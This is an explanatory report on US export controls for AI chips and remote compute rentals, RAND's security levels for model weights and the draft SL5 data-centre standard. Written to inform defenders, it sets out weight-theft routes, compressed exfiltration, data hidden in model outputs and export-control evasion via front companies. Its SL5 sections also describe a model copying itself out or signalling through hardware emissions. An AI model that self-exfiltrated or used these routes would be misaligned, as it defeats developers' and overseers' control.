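BIS eased its controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Most shipments there need a licence, but Legal 500 explains that officials presume approval. No licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on BIS's list of pre-approved companies. Neither concession overrides the data-centre control, so an approved company in Abu Dhabi that rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer could still need a licence.

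The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Commerce also threatened import restrictions and Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia was already tightening its supervision. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Power records could reveal that a data centre had far fewer chips than it claimed, but not which customers were using them.

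### Duties on foundries and chip packagers

A Chinese company might also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign factory, or foundry, to make it. The foundry needs to know whether the finished product will be a controlled data-centre chip, but the designer could misdescribe it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this in January 2025 with procedures for foundries and for the companies that test and package chips. These procedures require a foundry to presume that certain chips made with advanced manufacturing processes fall under 3A090 and are for data centres, unless it can establish otherwise.

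A foundry could overcome this presumption in several ways. It could show that the designer was "approved" or "authorized" under the rules or, in some cases, rely on statements about the characteristics of the finished chip. The November 2026 rule removes two of these ways for designers that are in, or have their ultimate parent in, any of the roughly 45 countries, so these designers generally have to be approved or authorized. Foundries must check both location and ownership, because a designer in Germany with a Chinese parent would otherwise escape the restriction.

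BIS also added a requirement that foundries and packagers get a licence to send certain data-centre chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight warn that this could immediately disrupt some companies in friendly countries. A designer headquartered in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as authorised because of its location, so it needs individual approval even if it has no connection with China.

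### Whether BIS had the power to issue the rule

The main legal objection to the rule is that BIS had previously acted as if it lacked the power to issue it. BIS had said for more than a decade that computing power was a service outside the EAR, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale does not call the rule unlawful, but considers it unclear whether the existing statute supports all of it.

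BIS answers that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because the supplier needs a licence to send the chips, which are plainly subject to the EAR, and the rental is only the use that triggers the requirement. BIS has controlled chips for supercomputers in the same way since 2022. An agency may also support a bill to get clearer authority, without conceding that it has none.

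For chips already abroad, BIS relies on the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use within a foreign country. That definition gives BIS a basis for requiring a licence when an operator takes on a large Chinese customer for the first time. It is a weaker basis for the 90-day deadline for operators continuing an old contract, since they aren't shipping chips or changing how they are used. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition these operators would be violating. The threat of future export restrictions could still persuade an operator to comply if it needs new chips every few years.

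BIS's reading of the 2023 requirement is more controversial because it applies to the past. BIS says that chips for a data centre whose main remote user was a Chinese company have needed a licence since 2023, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. In BIS's favour, the words "for an entity" are broad enough to include a company that rents, and the old opinions concerned the renting service, not the sale of chips to support it. But BIS did not explain this reading in 2023, when it was asking cloud providers for their views on KYC checks. Reporting a violation now means accepting BIS's interpretation, but a company that stays silent risks a penalty if BIS is right. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before reporting.

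Courts may not resolve these questions soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work under it from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies, which leaves companies with few grounds for a challenge. Congress could settle them by passing the bill, but it would have to start again in January 2027 if the Senate did not act before the session ended. Lawyers were still analysing the rule in its original form on 3 December, when Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney published *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

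### Shell companies, split workloads and American data centres

A Chinese company could get past a data centre's ownership checks by renting through a new firm in Dubai or Tokyo whose registered owner has no visible connection with China. If that firm provided complete but false documents, BIS's presumption of knowledge would not apply, because the data centre would have answered every question. The operator would have to notice other warning signs, such as a customer with no history or obvious source of income that wants thousands of chips. Katten also flags large dedicated clusters and opaque resellers or brokers. These checks would probably catch careless evasion, but an operator in Jakarta is unlikely to uncover a well-prepared front that intelligence agencies have missed.

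A customer could also spread its rentals across operators. Renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies would give it 7,000 chips without any of the ten exceeding the threshold. The definition of linked data centres partly addresses this. To train one large model on all the chips, the customer would have to connect the sites and move a lot of data between them, and BIS might then count them together. Slow connections between distant sites would also make the training less efficient. But each operator sees only its own part, so someone else would have to discover the arrangement. The customer could also run finished models or separate experiments at each site without connecting them. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing very large training runs than to limiting the total computing power that Chinese companies rent.

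The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could still rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, although American authorities can investigate an operator there more easily than one in Southeast Asia. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS a firmer basis for controlling such rentals, because it would directly cover access to the technology as well as hardware shipments.

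## RAND's five security levels for model weights

None of the export rules described so far requires an American developer to protect weights that it keeps in the United States. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), provides the usual terms for judging that protection. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop. An official or customer can therefore ask which attackers could steal a model, as well as whether its developer follows good practice.

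The levels deal almost entirely with the theft of model weights. RAND focused on weights partly because they are so expensive to reproduce, the reason BIS later gave in the Diffusion Rule. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. RAND left out tampering with a model and misuse through its normal interface. It also left out open-weight models, since guarding one copy is pointless once anyone can download another.

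### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government specialists in national security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. With the experts' help, it sorted attackers by skills, money, staff and existing access into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

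RAND compiled a list of 38 ways to steal model weights. It included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened in secret. The experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They were asked to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security.

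RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker attacker classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals and its own staff does not need defences against those routes. RAND also revised the lists of defences in further rounds with the experts, partly so that several defences would overlap in case one failed.

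### Nine types of attack

RAND divided the 38 routes into nine types and collected examples from past attacks, mostly on systems that had nothing to do with AI.

| Type of attack | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Hackers got into the password manager LastPass through an old flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. |
| Using stolen credentials | 4 | In 2022 a hacker got into Uber by deceiving staff, even though the company used a second login step. |
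| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | The SolarWinds hackers forged the digital tokens that prove a user's identity to Microsoft's cloud. |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with overly broad permissions. |
| Attacking the AI system | 5 | Researchers extracted part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. |
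| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Malware has repeatedly crossed into offline networks on USB sticks. |
| Getting physical access | 7 | Criminals posing as night cleaners put devices that record typing on computers at a London bank. |
| Attacking the supply chain | 3 | Hackers reached the retailer Target, and the data of 110 million customers, through its heating and ventilation supplier. |
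| Recruiting or coercing people | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade. |

Attackers usually combine these methods. They might phish an employee's password, use it to enter the internal network, and exploit a software flaw there to reach the weights. A developer that is strong against one type of attack can still lose its weights to another, because armed guards don't stop phishing emails. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND found a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a device.

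### What each level should stop

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside penetration tests |
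| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Few copies, restricted interfaces, approval by two people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a fully isolated network or in specialised secure hardware, eight layers |

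A security layer counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. RAND asks for more layers at the higher levels because state attackers are likely to have many "zero-days", software flaws that the maker has not discovered and so has not fixed.

The same country can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. An OC4 operation is one of a hundred or more that a leading agency can run in a year, while an OC5 operation is among the few that its government considers most important. An OC5 operation can involve the equivalent of 1,000 specialists working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. A developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to guess how high a priority its model is for a foreign government.

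RAND expects systems at SL1 to SL4 to "likely thwart" their attackers, but it defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it considered SL5 unachievable. SL2 also differs greatly from SL3 because SL2 assumes that the attacker comes from outside. RAND called insiders one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at SL2.

### One engineer's request to read a weight file

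Suppose an engineer at a developer with SL3 security wants to read a weight file because a model has behaved strangely since its latest round of training.

From SL2 upwards, the developer keeps weights only on servers, not on laptops. At SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places where researchers cannot make extra copies. This blocks thieves who look for a forgotten copy with weaker protection. Hackers once got Uber's user data from such copies, which were backups outside the company's main systems.

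Next, the engineer has to show that she needs access. Under the principle of least privilege, employees get only the permissions their work requires, so a hacker who takes over a random employee's account probably won't get access to the weights. RAND suggests that at most 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 be able to work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 be able to copy them.

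She then logs in with a hardware security key, a small device she must have with her. A fake login page can capture a password and the code from a phone app, and criminals rent out software for this at $400 a month. The key protects against fake pages because it responds only to the genuine site. If she pauses for more than about a minute, she may have to use the key again.

RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access, which is especially important for administrators. Experts told RAND that some staff in technical operations or legal departments have emergency access to all of a system's encryption keys, which bypasses its other defences. If an administrator's rights lapse when a task is finished, someone who steals the login a month later gains much less.

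A member of the security team reviews the engineer's request, which can cause a significant delay. If the engineer wants to change the code that controls access to the weights, at least two people have to approve the change. A full copy of the weights needs several approvals, including one from a senior executive. These rules stop a bribed employee, or a hacker with one stolen account, from acting alone. SL4 adds a waiting period, such as 24 hours, for changes to that code, so that a hacker who controls several accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

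The system records each user's actions in a log that nobody can edit. Staff check samples of the activity, and software looks for unusual patterns, such as a jump in outgoing data. Logging can reveal a slow theft before the thief has finished, and it may deter employees who know about it, but it does not block theft. RAND also suggests planting a fake weight file that triggers an alarm when someone opens it, although many experts doubt that such traps work.

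Even after all these checks, the engineer does not get the file. At SL3 nobody can read the weights directly in normal work, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. She has three other options:

- use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer
- run any code she likes in a secure environment that limits how much data can leave
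- work freely on an isolated computer, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices

These limited interfaces are the main technical defence against a dishonest engineer, or a hacker posing as an honest one. How well the second option works depends on its data limit. RAND gives the example of 50 accounts that can each take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one account would need over 230 years to take out a model the size of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, and all 50 together would need almost five years. But RAND warns that a compressed copy with four bits per weight can still perform decently, and that for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. On those assumptions, the 50 accounts could take out a useful part of the model in seven months.

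RAND's examples also conflict with each other. RAND suggests a total limit of 1 per cent of the weights per year, or 28 gigabytes for a model of this size, but the 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes. A developer that wants the protection RAND describes would have to use the 1 per cent limit.

The last safeguard is the insider-threat programme, which targets bribery, extortion and spies who apply for jobs. The developer checks engineers' backgrounds when it hires them, screens them again every six months while they have access, and trains their colleagues to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking sensitive material, which found that people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. Even a loyal engineer can be recruited, because a foreign agent can hide who they work for. For example, the agent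 can pose as a campaigner for openness to an engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive.

### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls that computer could then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a "trusted execution environment", protected hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND recommends it from SL4 upwards, set up as follows:

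1. The protected hardware generates an encryption key and never releases it.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with that key.
3. The hardware runs only code that reviewers have audited and signed in advance.
4. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out nothing except the model's answer.

With confidential computing, a cloud provider's administrator who copied a machine's memory would get only encrypted data. This matters because developers often run their models on other companies' computers. The experts disagreed about many measures but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step.

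When RAND assessed confidential computing in mid-2024, it was not yet ready for commercial use at scale, and the versions available on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Capable attackers have many ways to extract secrets from a machine in their possession, such as freezing its memory chips with liquid nitrogen or disturbing a transistor with a laser. A flaw in the audited code could also release the weights. The hardware does not prevent distillation either, because attackers can train another model on the answers the system is designed to provide.

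Sella Nevo, the report's first author, later proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government fund research on confidential computing designed for AI. This research would include protection against "side-channel" attacks, in which someone infers a secret from traces such as a chip's power use or response time.

### What RAND has added since 2024

In 2024 RAND said that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules. It has since been working on something more formal for SL3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held a two-day workshop on AI data centres in July 2026, and the agenda (NIST, 2026) includes a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard", in the same session as a talk on SL5.

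SL3 is a sensible level to standardise first because it is the lowest one that covers insiders, and the experts interviewed in 2024 disagreed mainly about its details. An auditor would also need more precise requirements than the original list contains. For example, "security-minded hardware sourcing" leaves a lot to interpretation.

RAND has also extended the framework from weights to the research ideas behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why these ideas are valuable to a rival. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A country short of chips could therefore gain a lot by stealing a method that gets more performance from each chip.

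Ideas are harder to guard than a file of weights because they are in documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain them and define a separate set of five protection levels for them. The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know a whole method. A developer might aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its ideas if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. At the higher levels, protecting ideas could require isolated workplaces and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

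The third addition, in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is a strategy for data centres that would run trained models under SL5 protection. They would use strict partitions between systems and "data diodes", which let data flow in only one direction. RAND says that developers and governments could build such centres now with proven technology. This seems to reverse its 2024 position. Nevo had written that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states.

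The design avoids some of the difficulty by using fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, restrictions that most commercial services could not accept. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so its claim that the centres are feasible has not yet been tested in practice.

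### How much the levels depend on judgement

RAND's security levels rest largely on expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the 38 attack routes, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of scores. RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for companies that would have to pay for the security measures and put up with the inconvenience.

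The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that fully implements the SL4 list can therefore say that it follows RAND's advice, but it has much weaker grounds for saying that a foreign intelligence agency could not steal its model.

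RAND could not have relied on statistics, because states try to keep their successful attacks secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on known cases would make the most capable attackers look less dangerous than they are. RAND had evidence that most of the attack routes work, since attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. The evidence is much weaker on whether a particular set of defences would stop a particular class of attacker.

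The scores also reflect what attackers could do in 2024. Nevo expects AI models to give less-resourced attackers new abilities. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, a model did most of the tactical work, which suggests how this could happen. If a small criminal group can do what once took a large team, a developer that keeps every SL3 measure in place could still lose some of the protection SL3 is supposed to provide.

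### Why nobody can fully test the highest levels

A developer can test much of SL3 directly. RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team, giving it the system's design, its code and an employee's login, and seeing whether the team can reach the weights. At SL4, the developer's own staff would also try to smuggle data out of the protected system, and software inside that system would keep trying to connect to the internet.

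A commercial team cannot imitate a top-priority state operation, because it lacks the secret tools, the years of preparation and the legal freedom to bribe or threaten people. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception. The developer would learn something useful if they got in, while a failed attack would be encouraging but not conclusive, since another country's agencies may have different tools and accept more risk.

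A long period without a known theft would not show that the weights are secure. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

### What strict access costs researchers

SL3 made it harder for the engineer in the example to find out why a model was behaving strangely. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally need full access to the weights, so they do not fit any of its three approved interfaces. The restrictions therefore also affect research meant to make models safer. Developers could rebuild the tools to work through a restricted interface or move the research to isolated computers, though RAND expects using isolated computers to be more expensive and harder to scale.

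The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces reduce the conflict, because a developer can let more people use the weights if few of them can copy them. Such interfaces work well for someone who only needs the model's answers, but less well for a researcher who does not yet know which part of the model to examine.

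Experts disagreed just as much about limits on outgoing data. Some thought they would prevent theft with little effect on normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. At SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to limit all data leaving a protected system to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a 2.8-terabyte model, that is 140 gigabytes a year, or about 4.4 kilobytes per second. This is one-fortieth of the rate at which the Diffusion Rule would have required a locked-down interface.

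At roughly four bytes per token, a limit of 4.4 kilobytes per second allows about 1,100 tokens per second, enough for some 20 users receiving 50 tokens per second each. A popular chatbot would therefore need a very large number of separately protected systems. If each system had its own limit, a thief who controlled 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the whole model within a year. On these figures, a limit strict enough to protect the weights would be hard to combine with a mass-market service. RAND says more research is needed to set the threshold.

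Competition makes developers less willing to accept such costs. Nevo argues that a company falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security, and that it would bear only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state compromised its systems. He therefore wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 in advance, so that companies or agencies can adopt them quickly if a model needs them.

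## The draft Security Level 5 standard for AI data centres

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out what a developer would have to build to reach the top of RAND's scale. It released version 0.1 of its plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026 and posted it on the preprint site arXiv in May. The draft is not binding, and the group expects to revise it substantially.

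Lisa Thiergart leads the group with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. In a May 2025 talk, she put its size at around 40 people (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). By the time of the draft, about 100 people were working on the technical side alone, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), with a note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

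The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. (The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months.) The first version covers only buildings, hardware and a vetted workforce, because these take years to prepare. Later versions will add more ordinary controls, starting from the Defense Department's requirements for classified cloud systems.

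Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for a developer whose models are close to automating AI research. They expect such models to be worth more to the developer for its own research than as a product. The draft aims to protect more than RAND did in 2024, including research software, training data and model outputs, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre as a kind of insider, but leaves measures aimed specifically at that threat for later.

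The design has no public interface. A developer that sold a model to the public would have to keep another copy of the weights on less protected servers, so SL5 could fully protect a model only while it stayed inside the company.

### Enclaves within an isolated network

All SL5 work takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks for the machines that need direct access to the weights. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all happen in these enclaves.

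Suppose a protected model is designing an experiment. It writes a plan inside the enclave, and the plan passes through a limited-bandwidth connection into the wider SL5 network. Less sensitive machines there write and run the experimental code in a confined environment. The code never runs beside the weights, because the enclave accepts only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and interactive coding is banned there. A thief who took over the experimental machine would still have to get the weights through the limited-bandwidth connection and then out of the isolated network.

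Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly over a network. If a developer needs to move more data than the bandwidth limit allows, someone has to carry it on an encrypted drive. Because this bypasses the limit, security depends heavily on who can authorise a transfer. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve operations on the weights, at least one of them a custodian with the highest staff clearance.

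The wider SL5 network may link several sites, including researchers' offices. Every link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. The second device encrypts the traffic again, so if one device has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other still protects the traffic. The draft takes this requirement from the NSA's "Rule of Two" for protecting classified data with commercial products. Using different suppliers doesn't help if both use the same flawed component, which is one reason to examine the suppliers' own supply chains.

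### Rooms built like those for secrets

Every machine and terminal on the SL5 network must be in a "red zone", a room built to the relevant parts of the rules for facilities that handle highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that muffles sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, and may not bring in wireless devices.

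Red zones also need shielding against electromagnetic leaks, because a skilled attacker can reconstruct information from the signals computers emit. In the enclaves, the racks that process protected models need their own 100-decibel shielding across a wide range of frequencies, which cuts the power of an escaping signal to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a message.

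In some places the draft is stricter than the rules it borrows from. Classified facilities need armoured, alarmed cable routes only for unencrypted traffic, whereas the draft requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves a red zone. The draft is weaker on inspection. The government accredits classified facilities, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site manager would do the accrediting, even though the company would lose money if the building failed. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

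### Chips, suppliers and staff

The draft calls for AI chips that protect model weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. This is a stricter form of the confidential computing that RAND recommends. The chip, rather than the host computer, controls access to the chip's memory, and it encrypts what it sends to other chips. The chip also needs protection against physical tampering, which might include erasing its secrets when someone opens it.

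A related idea is a hardware module built specifically to hold weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which security projects mattered most. A "tamper-proof secure weight module" ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth. Both rankings are expert opinion, and three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. A module would have to protect the weights during computation as well as in storage, because otherwise a thief could steal them once they left the module.

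Altering a chip in the factory can defeat a secure design, so under the draft standard developers would keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and check parts for counterfeits and tampering, for example with X-rays. They would also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory. They would hold training data in a separate staging area while software scans it for content meant to corrupt a model, and people would review what the software flags. According to the draft, the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

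Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. All of them fill in a private version of the US government's background questionnaire, and the company also interviews references for those at the top two levels. Staff at the highest level accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company screens them again every 13 months, rather than every six months as RAND suggested for SL3, but monitors them intensively in between.

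The escort rules could be very disruptive. Only people with the highest clearance may enter a red zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Because all the SL5 network's terminals are in red zones, the rules, read literally, would require an ordinary researcher to have either the highest clearance or a colleague who has it standing by all day. *Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force's revised guidance, ties vetting to unescorted access to the enclaves. This would be easier to work with if the escort rule changed in the same way.

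Companies also cannot see what a government investigator can, such as intelligence records. The revised guidance therefore offers a choice between a formal partnership with the government and the company's own system of levels. A partnership gives more assurance but may need new legal authority. American policy has moved some way towards partnerships. Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form them with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting as one possible form.

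### How 43 controls extend a general catalogue

The detailed requirements are an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from NIST, the US standards institute. Many of NIST's controls have blanks for an organisation to fill in. The overlay repeats NIST's text, fills some of the blanks and adds guidance for SL5.

| Control in NIST's catalogue | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
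| Use diverse technology for components the organisation chooses (SC-29) | At least two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites |
| Restrict unescorted access to people with a suitable clearance (PE-2(3)) | The highest staff level, with two people present |
| Allow only authorised software (CM-7(5)) | Tested and signed code, with no interactive coding in the enclaves |
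| Prevent data theft and test the defences (SC-7(10)) | A hardware limit on the data leaving an enclave |

The draft covers 43 controls in ten families. Fourteen concern purchasing and the supply chain, and ten of those mainly refer to a separate NIST guide on supply-chain risk. Most of the new material is in the controls on networks, chips and access to the model weights.

An overlay saves work for companies that already follow NIST's catalogue, since they can see what is different. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended the same approach in its review of data-centre standards, and NIST has published a draft of its own, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). But Thiergart and colleagues leave many details open, including how often a company must test its defences against theft, which tamper protection it should use and how much data may leave an enclave,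 so two developers could follow their draft and end up with very different protection.

### How much a bandwidth limit slows a thief

The limit on outgoing data is meant to work even after every other defence has failed. A thief who controls the enclave's software still cannot send data faster than the hardware allows:

time to copy the weights = size in bits ÷ bits per second

Stealing one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, and the security team might not discover the theft until the next morning. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

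A connection at 1 megabit per second could carry out a one-terabyte file of weights in 93 days, or almost four times in a year. RAND suggested a much lower limit for SL4, under which only about 5 per cent of the weights could leave in a year. For one terabyte, that is about 13 kilobits per second. The draft does not set a number because it depends on the size of the model and the time the developer needs to notice a theft.

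Compression makes every limit less effective. Developers normally compress a model so that it still runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) used this idea to shrink a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold, with little loss of accuracy after the repair. They claim that ratios of up to 100 are possible, which would cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days, but they inferred the higher ratios from how closely compressed weights matched the originals in other models.

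| Limit | One terabyte | Compressed 4-fold | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 6 days |
| 13 kilobits per second | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

The last column assumes that the terabyte holds weights at 16 bits each. A file already stored at 8 bits would shrink only about half as much. A frontier model may also lose more performance from such compression than the small model did.

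The shorter time also gives the defender fewer chances to notice the theft. In the simple model Brown and colleagues use, the thief's chance of success is (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 1 per cent, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds about 39 per cent of the time, while one who needs six days succeeds about 94 per cent of the time. A developer could respond with a lower limit, better detection or both. Brown and colleagues favour a hidden watermark in the weights because it is cheap and fairly robust, but it only helps to trace a model after the theft.

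A patient thief can also hide the weights in a model's ordinary answers. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and malicious software on the server can encode data in those choices while the text still reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the server's answers against what the model should have produced, which puts an upper bound on how much data anyone can hide in them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies statistics designed for continuous monitoring to the same problem, so the defender can keep testing as answers accumulate without deciding in advance when to stop. These methods would complement a limit well, since a slow leak gives the monitor more evidence.

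The hardest problem may be accommodating legitimate traffic. At four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each. A developer that wanted 100,000 such agents for automated research would need 160 megabits per second, which would let a thief take a terabyte in about 14 hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the bandwidth limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs, and call for other controls if they aren't.

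Developers can reduce the traffic by stripping out the model's working notes, combining results inside the enclave, or letting the protected model send only a short plan for weaker models outside to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) extends this approach through compression. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a limit on compressed text can be tighter with less effect on users. The strongest model could answer questions within a small allowance of bits, and a less capable model could write the full text. If such methods cut traffic a hundredfold, the 100,000 agents would need only 1.6 megabits per second. A developer would have to test whether the agents could still do good research that way.

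### Training across sites, and chips that do not exist yet

Restricting each enclave to one facility conflicts with training across several data centres. The sites would have to exchange updates that can be about as large as the model itself, far more than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a developer might exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives. Sites that normally synchronise every few seconds would then need a very different training method, and the draft says that training across sites may prove infeasible. The group asks for evidence on whether several encryption devices in series could make a long-distance connection safe enough, and might relax the requirement if they could.

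Suitable chips may not arrive in time. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected part of the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. VentureBeat describes encryption across a whole rack in the newer Rubin generation. That would help protect the links between chips, but it wouldn't be evidence that a chip can withstand an attacker who has a laser and several weeks to work on it.

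No current chip can stop what the draft calls a composition attack, in which a hacker runs several approved operations in an unintended order, for example to copy weights into a space meant for answers. The chip could check the order as well as each operation, as one research design does, or the developer could merge operations into larger blocks and verify each block. Merging operations doesn't need the chipmaker's help, but it makes software harder to write. Chipmakers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask several years ahead.

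The group also has smaller questions to resolve: how to give non-US citizens equivalent screening, and whether California and Illinois law would allow the monitoring it has in mind.

### Nevo's national sprint

The Task Force wants companies to be ready. In his essay for the Institute for Progress, Nevo wants the government to pay for much of the preparation over two to three years, because he doubts that competing companies will do enough on their own.

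The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the work. The NSA would help developers audit their software, and the defence research agency DARPA would pay for tools that rewrite insecure code and for mathematical proofs that programs behave as intended. BIS would map the supply chain for AI hardware and software, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with parts. The government would also share some of its anti-tamper technology, which it has previously withheld because it is sensitive.

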